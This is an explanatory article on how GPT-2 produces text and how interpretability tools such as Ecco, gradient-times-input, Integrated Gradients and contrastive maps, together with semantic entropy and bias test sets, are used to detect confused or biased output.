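# Detecting confusion and bias in generated text with language-model interpretability tools

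## How GPT-2 writes text and what the tools let us see

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes the probability that each word or word-piece in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Modern language models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned through training on large amounts of text. Engineers specify how the training runs but not the calculation that results, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what that calculation is. When a model writes something muddled or prejudiced, they can look for the cause in the earlier words that influenced the bad word and in the internal units that were active when the model produced it.

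Researchers worked out much of this on GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI at first withheld this model for fear of misuse, then released increasingly large versions until it published the full-size weights in November 2019. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters in 12 layers.

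### One prediction, step by step

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser and draws each stage of the calculation. In its example, the phrase "Data visualization empowers" becomes the four tokens "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers".

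The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers (Alammar, *The Illustrated GPT-2*, 2019). A second table holds another list of 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions a text can have, and the model adds the list for the token's position to the embedding. The sum is the starting value of the hidden state at that position. Twelve layers then update the hidden state in turn, each applying attention and then a feed-forward network.

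Attention moves information between positions. An attention head (GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer) computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. Each is a short list of numbers. Multiplying the query with a key gives a score. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then sums the values in those proportions. In Alammar's example, "A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings", a head working on "it" puts 50 per cent of its weight on "robot", 30 per cent on "a" and 19 per cent on "it" itself. A mask blocks all later positions, so information flows only forward. The weights are a poor record of which words mattered, because they leave out the size of the values they multiply (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

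The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, and it is where the neurons are. Its first half computes 3,072 different weighted sums of the hidden state and passes each through a fixed curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values that come out of this curve; the size of the value is the neuron's activation. In the second half, every neuron has its own fixed list of 768 numbers, which the network scales by the activation before adding everything up:

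feed-forward output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂

Here n is a neuron's activation and w is the list that belongs to that neuron. A particular pattern in the hidden state activates the neuron, which then pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction. Because the curve acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is more likely to represent something on its own than any one of the 768 numbers in the hidden state.

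Neither step overwrites the hidden state; each adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum, which for GPT-2 small comes to

h₁₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₀ is the embedding with its position, a₁ to a₁₂ are the outputs of attention and m₁ to m₁₂ those of the feed-forward networks. (The formula omits a rescaling step before each block, which researchers usually treat as constant for a given input.) A good deal of interpretability rests on this sum, since it lets a researcher ask how much one layer, one head or even one neuron added to the final state. Barez and colleagues also describe a rough division of labour: attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward networks often transform it and retrieve facts.

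To turn the final hidden state into a prediction, the model multiplies it by a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₅₀₂₅₇))

If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits.

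Software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, draw at random according to the probabilities, or limit the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling, for which Alammar suggests 40 as a middle ground) or to the smallest group whose probabilities together pass a threshold (top-p sampling). Before the softmax, the software divides all the logits by a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. In an illustration by Cho and colleagues, the token "visualize" has a probability of 73 per cent at a low temperature and 22 per cent at a high one, barely above the four other candidates. An odd word in the output may therefore be partly due to chance, because a random draw can select an unlikely token.

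GPT-2 adds the chosen token to the end of its input and repeats the calculation. It processes the text it has written so far, the generated prefix, without distinguishing it from the user's prompt. It also doesn't revise what it has written. Information only flows forward, so later tokens don't change the hidden states at earlier ones, and software saves time by storing the earlier tokens' keys and values for reuse. A false start remains in the input for every later prediction, and repeating a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. Alammar compares this to a phone keyboard that loops when its owner keeps pressing the first suggestion. When OpenAI launched GPT-2, it listed repetition among the model's failures, along with abrupt changes of topic and errors about the world, such as fires that burn under water.

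Today's assistants also write one token at a time, but their developers train them further to follow instructions. GPT-2 had no such training and only continues a text, so a user who wants a fact from it must write a passage that the fact would naturally complete. Researchers still use it because its weights are public, earlier studies have mapped parts of it in detail, and it is small. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran a whole study of GPT-2 small on a laptop. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens the model to the white mouse of the biology laboratory. Findings about GPT-2 may not apply to newer models, which differ in their parts as well as their training. DeepSeek-V3, for example, replaces the single feed-forward network with a set of alternatives and uses only some of them for any given token.

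### Ecco and the date of Shakespeare's birth

Ecco, a Python library by Jay Alammar, combines both kinds of inspection for GPT-2-style models. It runs in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and only examines models that are already trained. The first release computed attribution only for GPT-2 models, but later versions support several other model families and more attribution methods.

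*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) leads with an example in which GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, correctly completes a prompt for William Shakespeare's date of birth with 1564. The vocabulary has no single token for that year, so the model first predicts "15" and then, with "15" added to the input, predicts "64". Ecco computes a separate saliency map for each prediction. When the user hovers over "15", the prompt tokens are highlighted, with darker colours for higher scores. Hovering over "64" shows a different colouring, in which "15" is also scored as an input. The scores come from the gradient of the chosen token's logit, which measures how fast the logit changes when an input embedding changes slightly.

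In this example, the model produced "1564" through two calculations with different inputs, and the second depended on a token the model had already written. A reader can't see this from the finished text. To explain why a model wrote a certain phrase, an investigator has to examine each token in turn and include the previously generated tokens among the possible causes.

The map does not explain much of the prediction, including where the year came from. The year is not in the prompt, and the link between Shakespeare and 1564 lies in the parameters, which a map of the input does not show. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods indicate which parts of the input matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them. The map for "15" also covers only that token's logit, so it does not separate what favoured the sixteenth century over the seventeenth from what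 favoured a number of any kind. Because Ecco scales the scores to add up to 100 per cent, it would have drawn an equally tidy map for a wrong year, or for a token sampled despite its low probability. Testing whether Shakespeare's name decided the answer would require changing the name and running the model again.

For its second view, Ecco records the activation of every feed-forward neuron at every token. Alammar's *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020) demonstrates this on DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with six layers and 18,432 feed-forward neurons, which continues counting when given the text "1, 2, 3". A plot of the first 400 neurons in one layer shows that most are inactive at any given token. Alammar concedes that raw activations from a single run are hard to interpret, so Ecco can also use factorisation to group neurons that fire together, and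 can track how a token's rank changes from layer to layer. These views show the model's calculation more directly than a saliency map does, but a neuron can be active without affecting the output.

The switch from GPT-2 XL to DistilGPT-2 between these examples matters because a component found in one GPT-2 model may be in a different place in another, or missing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared DistilGPT-2 with GPT-2 small, the model whose predictions it learned to imitate. One test used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. GPT-2 small chose correctly between the two names 94.8 per cent of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. On a second test, which asks for a year later than one already given, DistilGPT-2 came much closer to GPT-2 small (87.3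 against 94.0 per cent). In that test, an attention head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 closely reproduced the behaviour of a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The hope behind such tools comes from computer vision. When a program labels a photograph "husky", a saliency map of the pixels can indicate whether the dog or the snow behind it led to the label. Alammar expects the same kind of check to work on text, "helping us detect errors and biases". When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, it stated that "Language models have biases" and described its own probes for gender, racial and religious bias as "not comprehensive".

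Alammar repeats Leavitt and Morcos's caution that researchers should use visualisation, which helps to build intuitions, as a starting point for hypotheses that a test could prove false. The laptop study by Moghadasi and Ghaderi shows how important that test can be. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts about giving and receiving, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model succeeded, meaning that its next word was the right name, on 79.7 per cent of them. The researchers then searched its activations for the sparse autoencoder features, rather than the neurons, that best separated failures from successes. These features are directions in the activations that a second network finds when it learns to describe the activations with few active units.

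The feature with the strongest link to failure was automatically labelled "cryptographic keys". It was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 93.3 per cent of those prompts, against 7.5 per cent of the others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's contribution from the hidden state and ran the 45 prompts again, and accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, or from three correct answers to two. It should have risen if the encryption sense of "keys" was making the model miss the right name. When they repeated the study with five different random selections of prompts, the model failed on between 75 and 93 per cent of the "keys" prompts each time, but this feature had the strongest link to failure in only one of the five.

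## Deciding what counts as confusion and what counts as bias

Moghadasi and Ghaderi could test their "cryptographic keys" feature because every prompt in their study had one right answer, the recipient's name. They could count GPT-2 small's failures before looking at any activations. Confused or biased text seldom has one right answer to check against, so an investigator has to define what counts as a failure. People label the outputs using that definition, and researchers judge a detector by how well its scores agree with the labels. If one label covers several different failures, researchers can't tell which of them the detector finds.

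Research on hallucination, the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact, has this problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on the subject and found that only 35 per cent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate such errors from answers that admit uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on labelled answers. The detectors gave their highest average score, 0.61 out of 1, to answers that already contained an admission such as "I am not sure". Confidently wrong answers averaged 0.54 or 0.43, depending on whether rewording the question could correct them. Grouping all these answers under a single label would make a detector look better than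 it is, because readers can spot the hedged answers without it.

### Four kinds of confusion

Sometimes a model spreads its probability over answers that cannot all be true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked the same question repeatedly about the target of the drug sotorasib, the model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. An investigator can look for this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and checking whether they contradict each other.

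A misleading association produces a steadier error. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created one in GPT-2-like models. They wrote profiles of 20,000 fictional people and set the probability, ρ, that a person's surname determined attributes such as birth city. Some detectors could pick out the models' false answers when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-5 and other current models. As a rough measure of association, they counted how often the things named in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The higher the count, the more consistently a model gave the same answer over ten runs, even when that answer was wrong. Resampling therefore does little to expose this kind of error. A better sign of it is a wrong answer that stays the same when resampled but changes when the investigator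 rewords the question or swaps the suspected cue, such as the surname.

A model can make such errors even when it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model reliably got right and put them in a new setting, for instance after a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong, and between 10 and 40 per cent of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

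When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it may make up an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those answers also disagree, so disagreement alone does not show that knowledge is missing. Kim and colleagues add a test that rewords the question. If no rewording produces the right answer, the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach. They found that about ten rewordings give stable labels. More rewordings might still produce a right answer, so the number of questions that fail the test is an upper limit on the number with missing knowledge.

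A simpler check is to ask about something that doesn't exist, because any details in the reply must be invented. *HalluLens* (2025) does this with made-up names such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 manga by an artist who doesn't exist. Invented titles were about 15 per cent of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and over 30 per cent of those from larger Pythia models. The smaller models repeated themselves more often.

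Repetition is the easiest kind of confusion to detect from the text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue thousands of web passages. When the model always took the most probable token, 73.66 per cent of its continuations were repetitive, compared with 0.28 per cent of human texts. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, study models that write out long chains of reasoning, and count a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appears at least 20 times. By this rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its responses at low temperature, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37 per cent. The rule misses loops in which the wording changes. One of their models kept rederiving the same fact before it began repeating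 itself exactly, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) warns that methods built to detect repeated word sequences miss such loops.

Models differ in what they have learned, so researchers have to label questions separately for each model, as Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did in *HACK*. To check the labels, the team altered the models' activations in a way that should help only if the right answer was already stored. This removed up to 22 per cent of the errors where they had judged the knowledge present and less than 8 per cent where they had judged it absent.

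### Entropy, and entropy over meanings

The usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability is entropy. For possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit. The three-token example in the previous section, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, comes to 1.20 bits. If GPT-2 gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability, the entropy would be 15.6 bits.

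High entropy at a single token often means only that the sentence could continue in many good ways. Eight equally likely nouns after "She put on her" give 3 bits of entropy, though all eight fit. An even split between "Sydney" and "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" gives only 1 bit, though half the probability is on a wrong answer. Holtzman and colleagues show that GPT-2's probabilities can be nearly flat over tens or hundreds of reasonable next words.

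Low entropy can be misleading too, because GPT-2's predictions become more certain as it repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely options for each token would make a text as hard to predict. Text generated by always choosing GPT-2 Large's most probable token had a perplexity of 1.50, while human text had a perplexity of 12.38. A detector that flagged unpredictable text would therefore miss the repetitive text and flag the human writing.

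Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to separate uncertainty about what to say from uncertainty about how to phrase it. Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if a second language model classifies each as implying the other in the context of the question. The method then computes the entropy over the groups instead of the wordings. The full version weights each answer by the probability assigned by the model that generated it, while a simpler version counts the answers and needs no access to those probabilities.

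Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the five sampled answers are "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome". If all five wordings count as different, each has a share of 0.2 and

H = 5 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits.

Grouping by meaning puts three answers under Paris and leaves one each for Lyon and Rome:

H = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.44 + 0.93 = 1.37 bits.

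The remaining 1.37 bits reflect a real disagreement. If the last two answers had been further ways of saying Paris, the first calculation would still have given 2.32 bits and the second would have given 0. (Farquhar and colleagues use natural logarithms; dividing their values by 0.693 converts them to bits.)

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings (0.5 is chance). The method can still group answers incorrectly. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about the launch of a television service, which caused a false alarm.

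A more serious limit is that five samples of the wrong answer "Lyon" would score 0 bits. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and try to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that no rewording corrects, so the two papers' results on "confabulation" are not directly comparable.

### Three standards of bias

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model makes a factual error when it guesses a stranger's birthplace from a surname. Many people would also call the guess biased, and might do so even if it were right. To label an output as biased, an investigator needs a standard for what the model should have written, and at least three are in use.

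Equal treatment requires the model's output to stay the same when only a social attribute in the prompt changes. Agreement with real-world statistics requires the model's probabilities to match actual frequencies. Avoiding stereotypes requires the model not to favour a stereotyped continuation over one that contradicts the stereotype.

The three conflict on a prompt as simple as "Maria works at the hospital as a". Suppose that 30 per cent of the women at the hospital are nurses and 10 per cent are doctors, while 10 per cent of the men are nurses and 30 per cent are doctors. An investigator compares the prompt with a copy that replaces "Maria" with "David".

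| Standard | Required after "Maria" | Required after "David" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Any probabilities | The same probabilities as after "Maria" |
| Real-world statistics | "nurse" 30%, "doctor" 10% | "nurse" 10%, "doctor" 30% |
| Avoidance of stereotypes | "nurse" no more likely than "doctor" | "doctor" no more likely than "nurse" |

A model that matches the hospital's staff figures fails the other two standards. A model that gives "nurse" 30 per cent and "doctor" 10 per cent after both names meets only the standard of equal treatment. A model that reverses the staff figures, making Maria the likely doctor and David the likely nurse, meets only the standard of avoiding the stereotype.

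Equal treatment is a suitable standard for decisions that the attribute should not affect, such as assessing a job application. Testing for it needs no outside data, and because only one thing in the prompt changes, a difference in the output has a clear cause. But some differences are appropriate, as in advice about pregnancy, and a name chosen to signal gender may also suggest age or class.

The statistical standard is easiest to defend for questions about groups. A model asked what share of nurses are women should give the true figure. The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the danger of applying such figures to individuals, since a surname that predicts birthplace on average can still lead a model to make a confident error about a particular person.

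Avoiding stereotypes matters most in stories and other open-ended writing, where facts don't determine a character's job and a model used by millions of people can spread a cliché widely. To apply this standard, someone has to list the stereotypes, which differ between countries and change over time. An investigator should therefore state the standard, and who would be harmed if the model violated it, before comparing any outputs.

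### StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and later test sets

Two early test sets use the third standard. StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, gives a model a context that mentions a group and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something meaningless. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that StereoSet has 16,995 items built on 321 terms for groups defined by gender, race, profession or religion, and that researchers have used it widely on models including GPT-2. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), by Nangia and colleagues, uses pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and tests which one the model gives a higher probability.

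CrowS-Pairs was designed for masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. GPT-2 predicts each word from only the text before it, so researchers have to adapt the scoring, for example by comparing the probabilities of the two whole sentences. That comparison is also affected by differences unrelated to prejudice, such as how common a name is.

Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check samples from both sets, and the workers approved 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62 per cent of comparable StereoSet items. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined both sets and two others. They found items that did not make clear which stereotype was at issue or why it was harmful, pairs that differed in more than the group mentioned, comparisons between groups that are not real counterparts, and grammatical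 errors. A model's preference within such a pair might reflect the grammar or an unrelated change of wording, so a total score over thousands of pairs is hard to interpret.

*StereoDetect* (2025) rebuilds part of StereoSet into a new dataset because of the original's pitfalls. Other evaluations use questions with a defensible right answer. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 and OpenAI still used for GPT-5 in 2025, a short passage mentions two people but doesn't specify which of them did something. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so a model that names the stereotyped person has made a checkable mistake. According to the 2025 survey, stereotype test sets commonly use inputs that differ only in their demographic content, and an investigator can write such pairs for the exact prompt that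 produced a suspicious output.

### The black-box baseline

Resampling and paired prompts use only the model's inputs and outputs. To test for suspected confusion, the investigator samples about ten answers, groups them by meaning, and repeats this with reworded questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 samples per prompt and checks whether the other samples support each claim in an answer, contradict it, or do neither.

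For suspected bias, the investigator changes the attribute and samples both versions many times, since two single outputs can differ by chance. Suppose "nurse" appears in four of ten samples for Maria and two of ten for David. If the true rate were 30 per cent for both names, a gap of two or more would still occur in about 46 per cent of such comparisons. With GPT-2, the investigator can avoid this sampling noise by reading the probabilities of "nurse" directly or by taking the ratio of the probabilities of "she" and "he".

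An internal method needs access to the model's weights and often a set of labelled examples, so it should do better than these simpler checks, though this can be hard to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's final hidden state to predict wrong answers. It reached an average AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy's 0.790, and did even worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from the one it was tested on. Other detectors that read activations are designed for a more modest goal. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), for example, trains probes to predict semantic entropy itself.

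Internal methods have the most room to improve on the baseline for errors that stay the same under resampling and rewording. Kim and colleagues found that uncertainty signals read from internal states detected such errors better than the other signals they compared. In the surname experiment, however, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on internal activations also lost accuracy as the misleading association grew stronger.

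## Computing and reading an attribution map

An attribution map gives each input token a score for how much it influenced a chosen output. It is often the first internal method to try when resampling or a paired prompt turns up something suspicious, because it needs no labelled examples and only a little more computation than running the model. Suppose GPT-2 continues "The nurse said" with "she". Before mapping that prediction, the investigator has to make four decisions.

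1. Which output token to explain. Here it is "she".
2. Which score to explain. The usual candidates are the token's logit, its probability, the logarithm of its probability, and the gap between its logit and another token's.
3. Which input tokens can receive credit. At this point the input is just the three tokens of the prompt. Later in the passage it also contains words the model wrote, and the investigator has to decide whether to count those as causes.
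4. Which method to use for dividing up the credit.

### Gradient times input

Ecco uses a method called gradient times input. The software runs the model to get the logit of "she", then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which consists of one slope for each of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding. As Alammar's paper on Ecco sets out, the library multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and takes the length of the resulting list:

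score = √((g₁x₁)² + (g₂x₂)² + … + (g₇₆₈x₇₆₈)²)

Here x₁ to x₇₆₈ are the numbers in the token's embedding and g₁ to g₇₆₈ are the slopes. Ecco then converts the scores to percentages of their total.

The slopes are multiplied by the embedding values because a steep slope has little effect where the embedding is close to zero. If the software added up the products, the sum would estimate how far the logit would fall if the token's embedding were reduced to zero, assuming the slopes stayed the same along the way. The sign of the sum would show whether the token raised the logit of "she" (positive) or lowered it (negative). Alammar used the length instead because a 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues had found that it worked better than the alternatives, though for text classification rather than text generation.

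A length is never negative, so the choice discards the direction of the influence. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and a longer prompt contains the words "nurse", "uncle" and "today". Let the products be 4 and 3 for "nurse", −4 and −3 for "uncle", and 4 and −4 for "today". The sums are 7, −7 and 0, so "nurse" favours "she", "uncle" opposes it and "today" has no net effect. The lengths are 5, 5 and about 5.7, so Ecco would colour "nurse" and "uncle" equally and "today" slightly darker. Someone looking for the source of a gendered pronoun could easily conclude from this map that "uncle" helped produce "she".

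Converting the scores to percentages also hides their size. Raw scores of 20, 10 and 10 become 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and so do raw scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. In the second case the prompt may have had almost no effect on the logit, but the map looks the same. The raw scores and the probability of the explained token are worth keeping next to any map drawn in percentages.

### Integrated Gradients

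A slope at a single point can also miss an input that matters. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

which rises until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The inputs could stand for two cues to a person's gender, such as "Maria" and "her", either of which is enough to make the model write "she". With both cues present, at (1, 1), the function is on its flat part. Both slopes are 0, so gradient times input gives 0 to each cue, although f would be 0 without them. Deleting one cue at a time doesn't reveal them either, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are also 1.

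Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a blank input, the baseline, to the real one. The attribution to input i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where b is the baseline and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. If the baseline is (0, 0), the path in the example runs through the points (α, α). Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on, so they average 0.5, and each cue receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

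The two attributions add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between f at the real input and f at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

A₁ + A₂ + … = f(x) − f(b)

In a language model, the attributions to the 768 numbers of an embedding add up to a signed score for the token, and the token scores add up to the change in the logit from the blank prompt to the real one. An investigator can use this completeness property to check the arithmetic. Software estimates the average by sampling the slopes at a fixed number of points. With five evenly spaced points (α = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), each cue in the example gets 0.4 and a fifth of the change is missing. With 25 points, each cue gets 0.48 and 4 per cent is missing.

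The choice of baseline is still arbitrary, even with completeness. With a baseline of (1, 0), the function is already at 1, so there is no change to divide up and both inputs get 0. Researchers disagree on what counts as a blank input for a language model. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses all-zero embeddings, whereas *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-text token. The straight path also passes through embeddings that belong to no real token. Nguyen points to two variants of the method that follow other paths and produce different scores.

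The identity also requires a function without sudden jumps. GPT-2 meets this requirement, but models such as DeepSeek-V3 don't, because they choose among alternative feed-forward networks (called experts) for each token. A small movement along the path can switch a token from one expert to another, which makes the output jump by an amount that the slopes don't capture. Nguyen measured the effect on 60 questions with one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The median unexplained share of the logit's change was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. (The figure can exceed 100 because a coarse calculation may overshoot.) When Nguyen forced the model to keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the median fell steadily from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. The resulting map leaves out any influence a word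 had on the choice of experts.

Some software displays scores that no longer satisfy completeness. Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text, used to add up the numbers for each token. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, version 0.3.3 changed the default to taking the length of each token's vector of numbers and then normalising, which makes every score positive, "also for integrated_gradients". The scores then add up to 1 regardless of how the logit changed, and an investigator who wants the signed values has to change the setting.

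### Why "she" instead of "he"

Even with signed scores and a good method, "The nurse said" is still difficult to interpret. "She" is likely there mostly because of grammar, which also makes "he" likely. The scores in the following invented example are signed sums from gradient times input.

| Token | Effect on the logit of "she" | Effect on the logit of "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
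| "nurse" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "said" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A map for "she" alone would give "said" 67 per cent of the credit and "nurse" 30 per cent. That reasonably explains why the model wrote a pronoun, but "said" raises both pronouns equally, and only "nurse" accounts for the difference between them.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining the difference directly. The user names the token the model chose (the target) and an alternative (the foil). The software then computes the gradient of the target's logit minus the foil's logit, and the remaining steps are the same as before. The same change works with erasure, a slower method that zeroes one token's embedding at a time and reruns the model. The contrastive version measures how much the gap between target and foil shrinks.

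The gap between two logits has a convenient meaning, because the softmax divides both tokens by the same total:

z(she) − z(he) = ln(p(she) / p(he))

A contrastive map therefore divides up the ratio of the two probabilities, the same quantity that an investigator can read from GPT-2 in a paired-prompt test. If the estimates in the table were exact, the 0.8 from "nurse" would multiply the odds of "she" over "he" by about 2.2. Converting the differences to percentages would hide the size of this effect, since "nurse" would get 100 per cent even if its score were 0.008.

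The choice of foil affects which words the map highlights. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". An ordinary gradient-times-input map mostly highlights the last word, "from", which takes a verb ending in "-ing". With "crying" as the foil, the map highlights "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. For a suspected factual error, a sensible foil is the right answer. For a suspected stereotype, it is the word the investigator would have expected if the attribute had been different.

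To test whether contrastive maps identify better evidence, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is paired with "Katherine can't help himself", and "Katherine" determines which is correct. They took 12 sets of such pairs, wrote rules to mark the deciding word in each sentence, and checked how highly each method ranked it in maps of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. They scored a map 1 if a deciding word ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if it ranked third and so on, then averaged the scores over sentences.

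On the "Katherine" type of sentence, gradient times input averaged 0.468 for GPT-2 without a foil, well below the 0.718 for random scores. Adding the foil raised it to 0.791 and raised erasure from 0.764 to 0.964. Contrast also improved results on most of the other sets, and the advantage tended to be larger where the deciding word was further from the prediction.

The contrastive method did worse than the ordinary one in some sets where the deciding word came immediately before the prediction. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", for example, the word "this" rules out "mice". Ordinary gradient times input scored 0.984 on such sentences, and the contrastive version scored only 0.507. The ordinary method tends to rank the last word highest, which is the right answer here, so its high score may have little to do with sensitivity to grammar. The test also assumes that GPT-2 relies on the word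 that determines the answer grammatically, so a map that ranked another word first might be correct about the model.

Yin and Neubig then tested whether the maps help people predict what GPT-2 will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, with either no map or one of four kinds, and had to say which word GPT-2 had preferred. Yin and Neubig chose 20 word pairs that are easy to confuse. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so nobody could do well by always picking the correct word. The study collected 4,000 judgements.

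| What participants saw | All examples | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% |
| Gradient times input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% |

The best maps raised accuracy by about four percentage points over no map. About 1.5 of those points came from contrast, a gain at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The last column, which covers cases where GPT-2 preferred the wrong word, matters most for finding faults. In those cases, participants with a contrastive map predicted the model's preference 52.25 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Participants rated contrastive erasure useful in 64.88 per cent of cases and ordinary erasure in 46.50 per cent, a much wider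 gap than the difference in accuracy justified.

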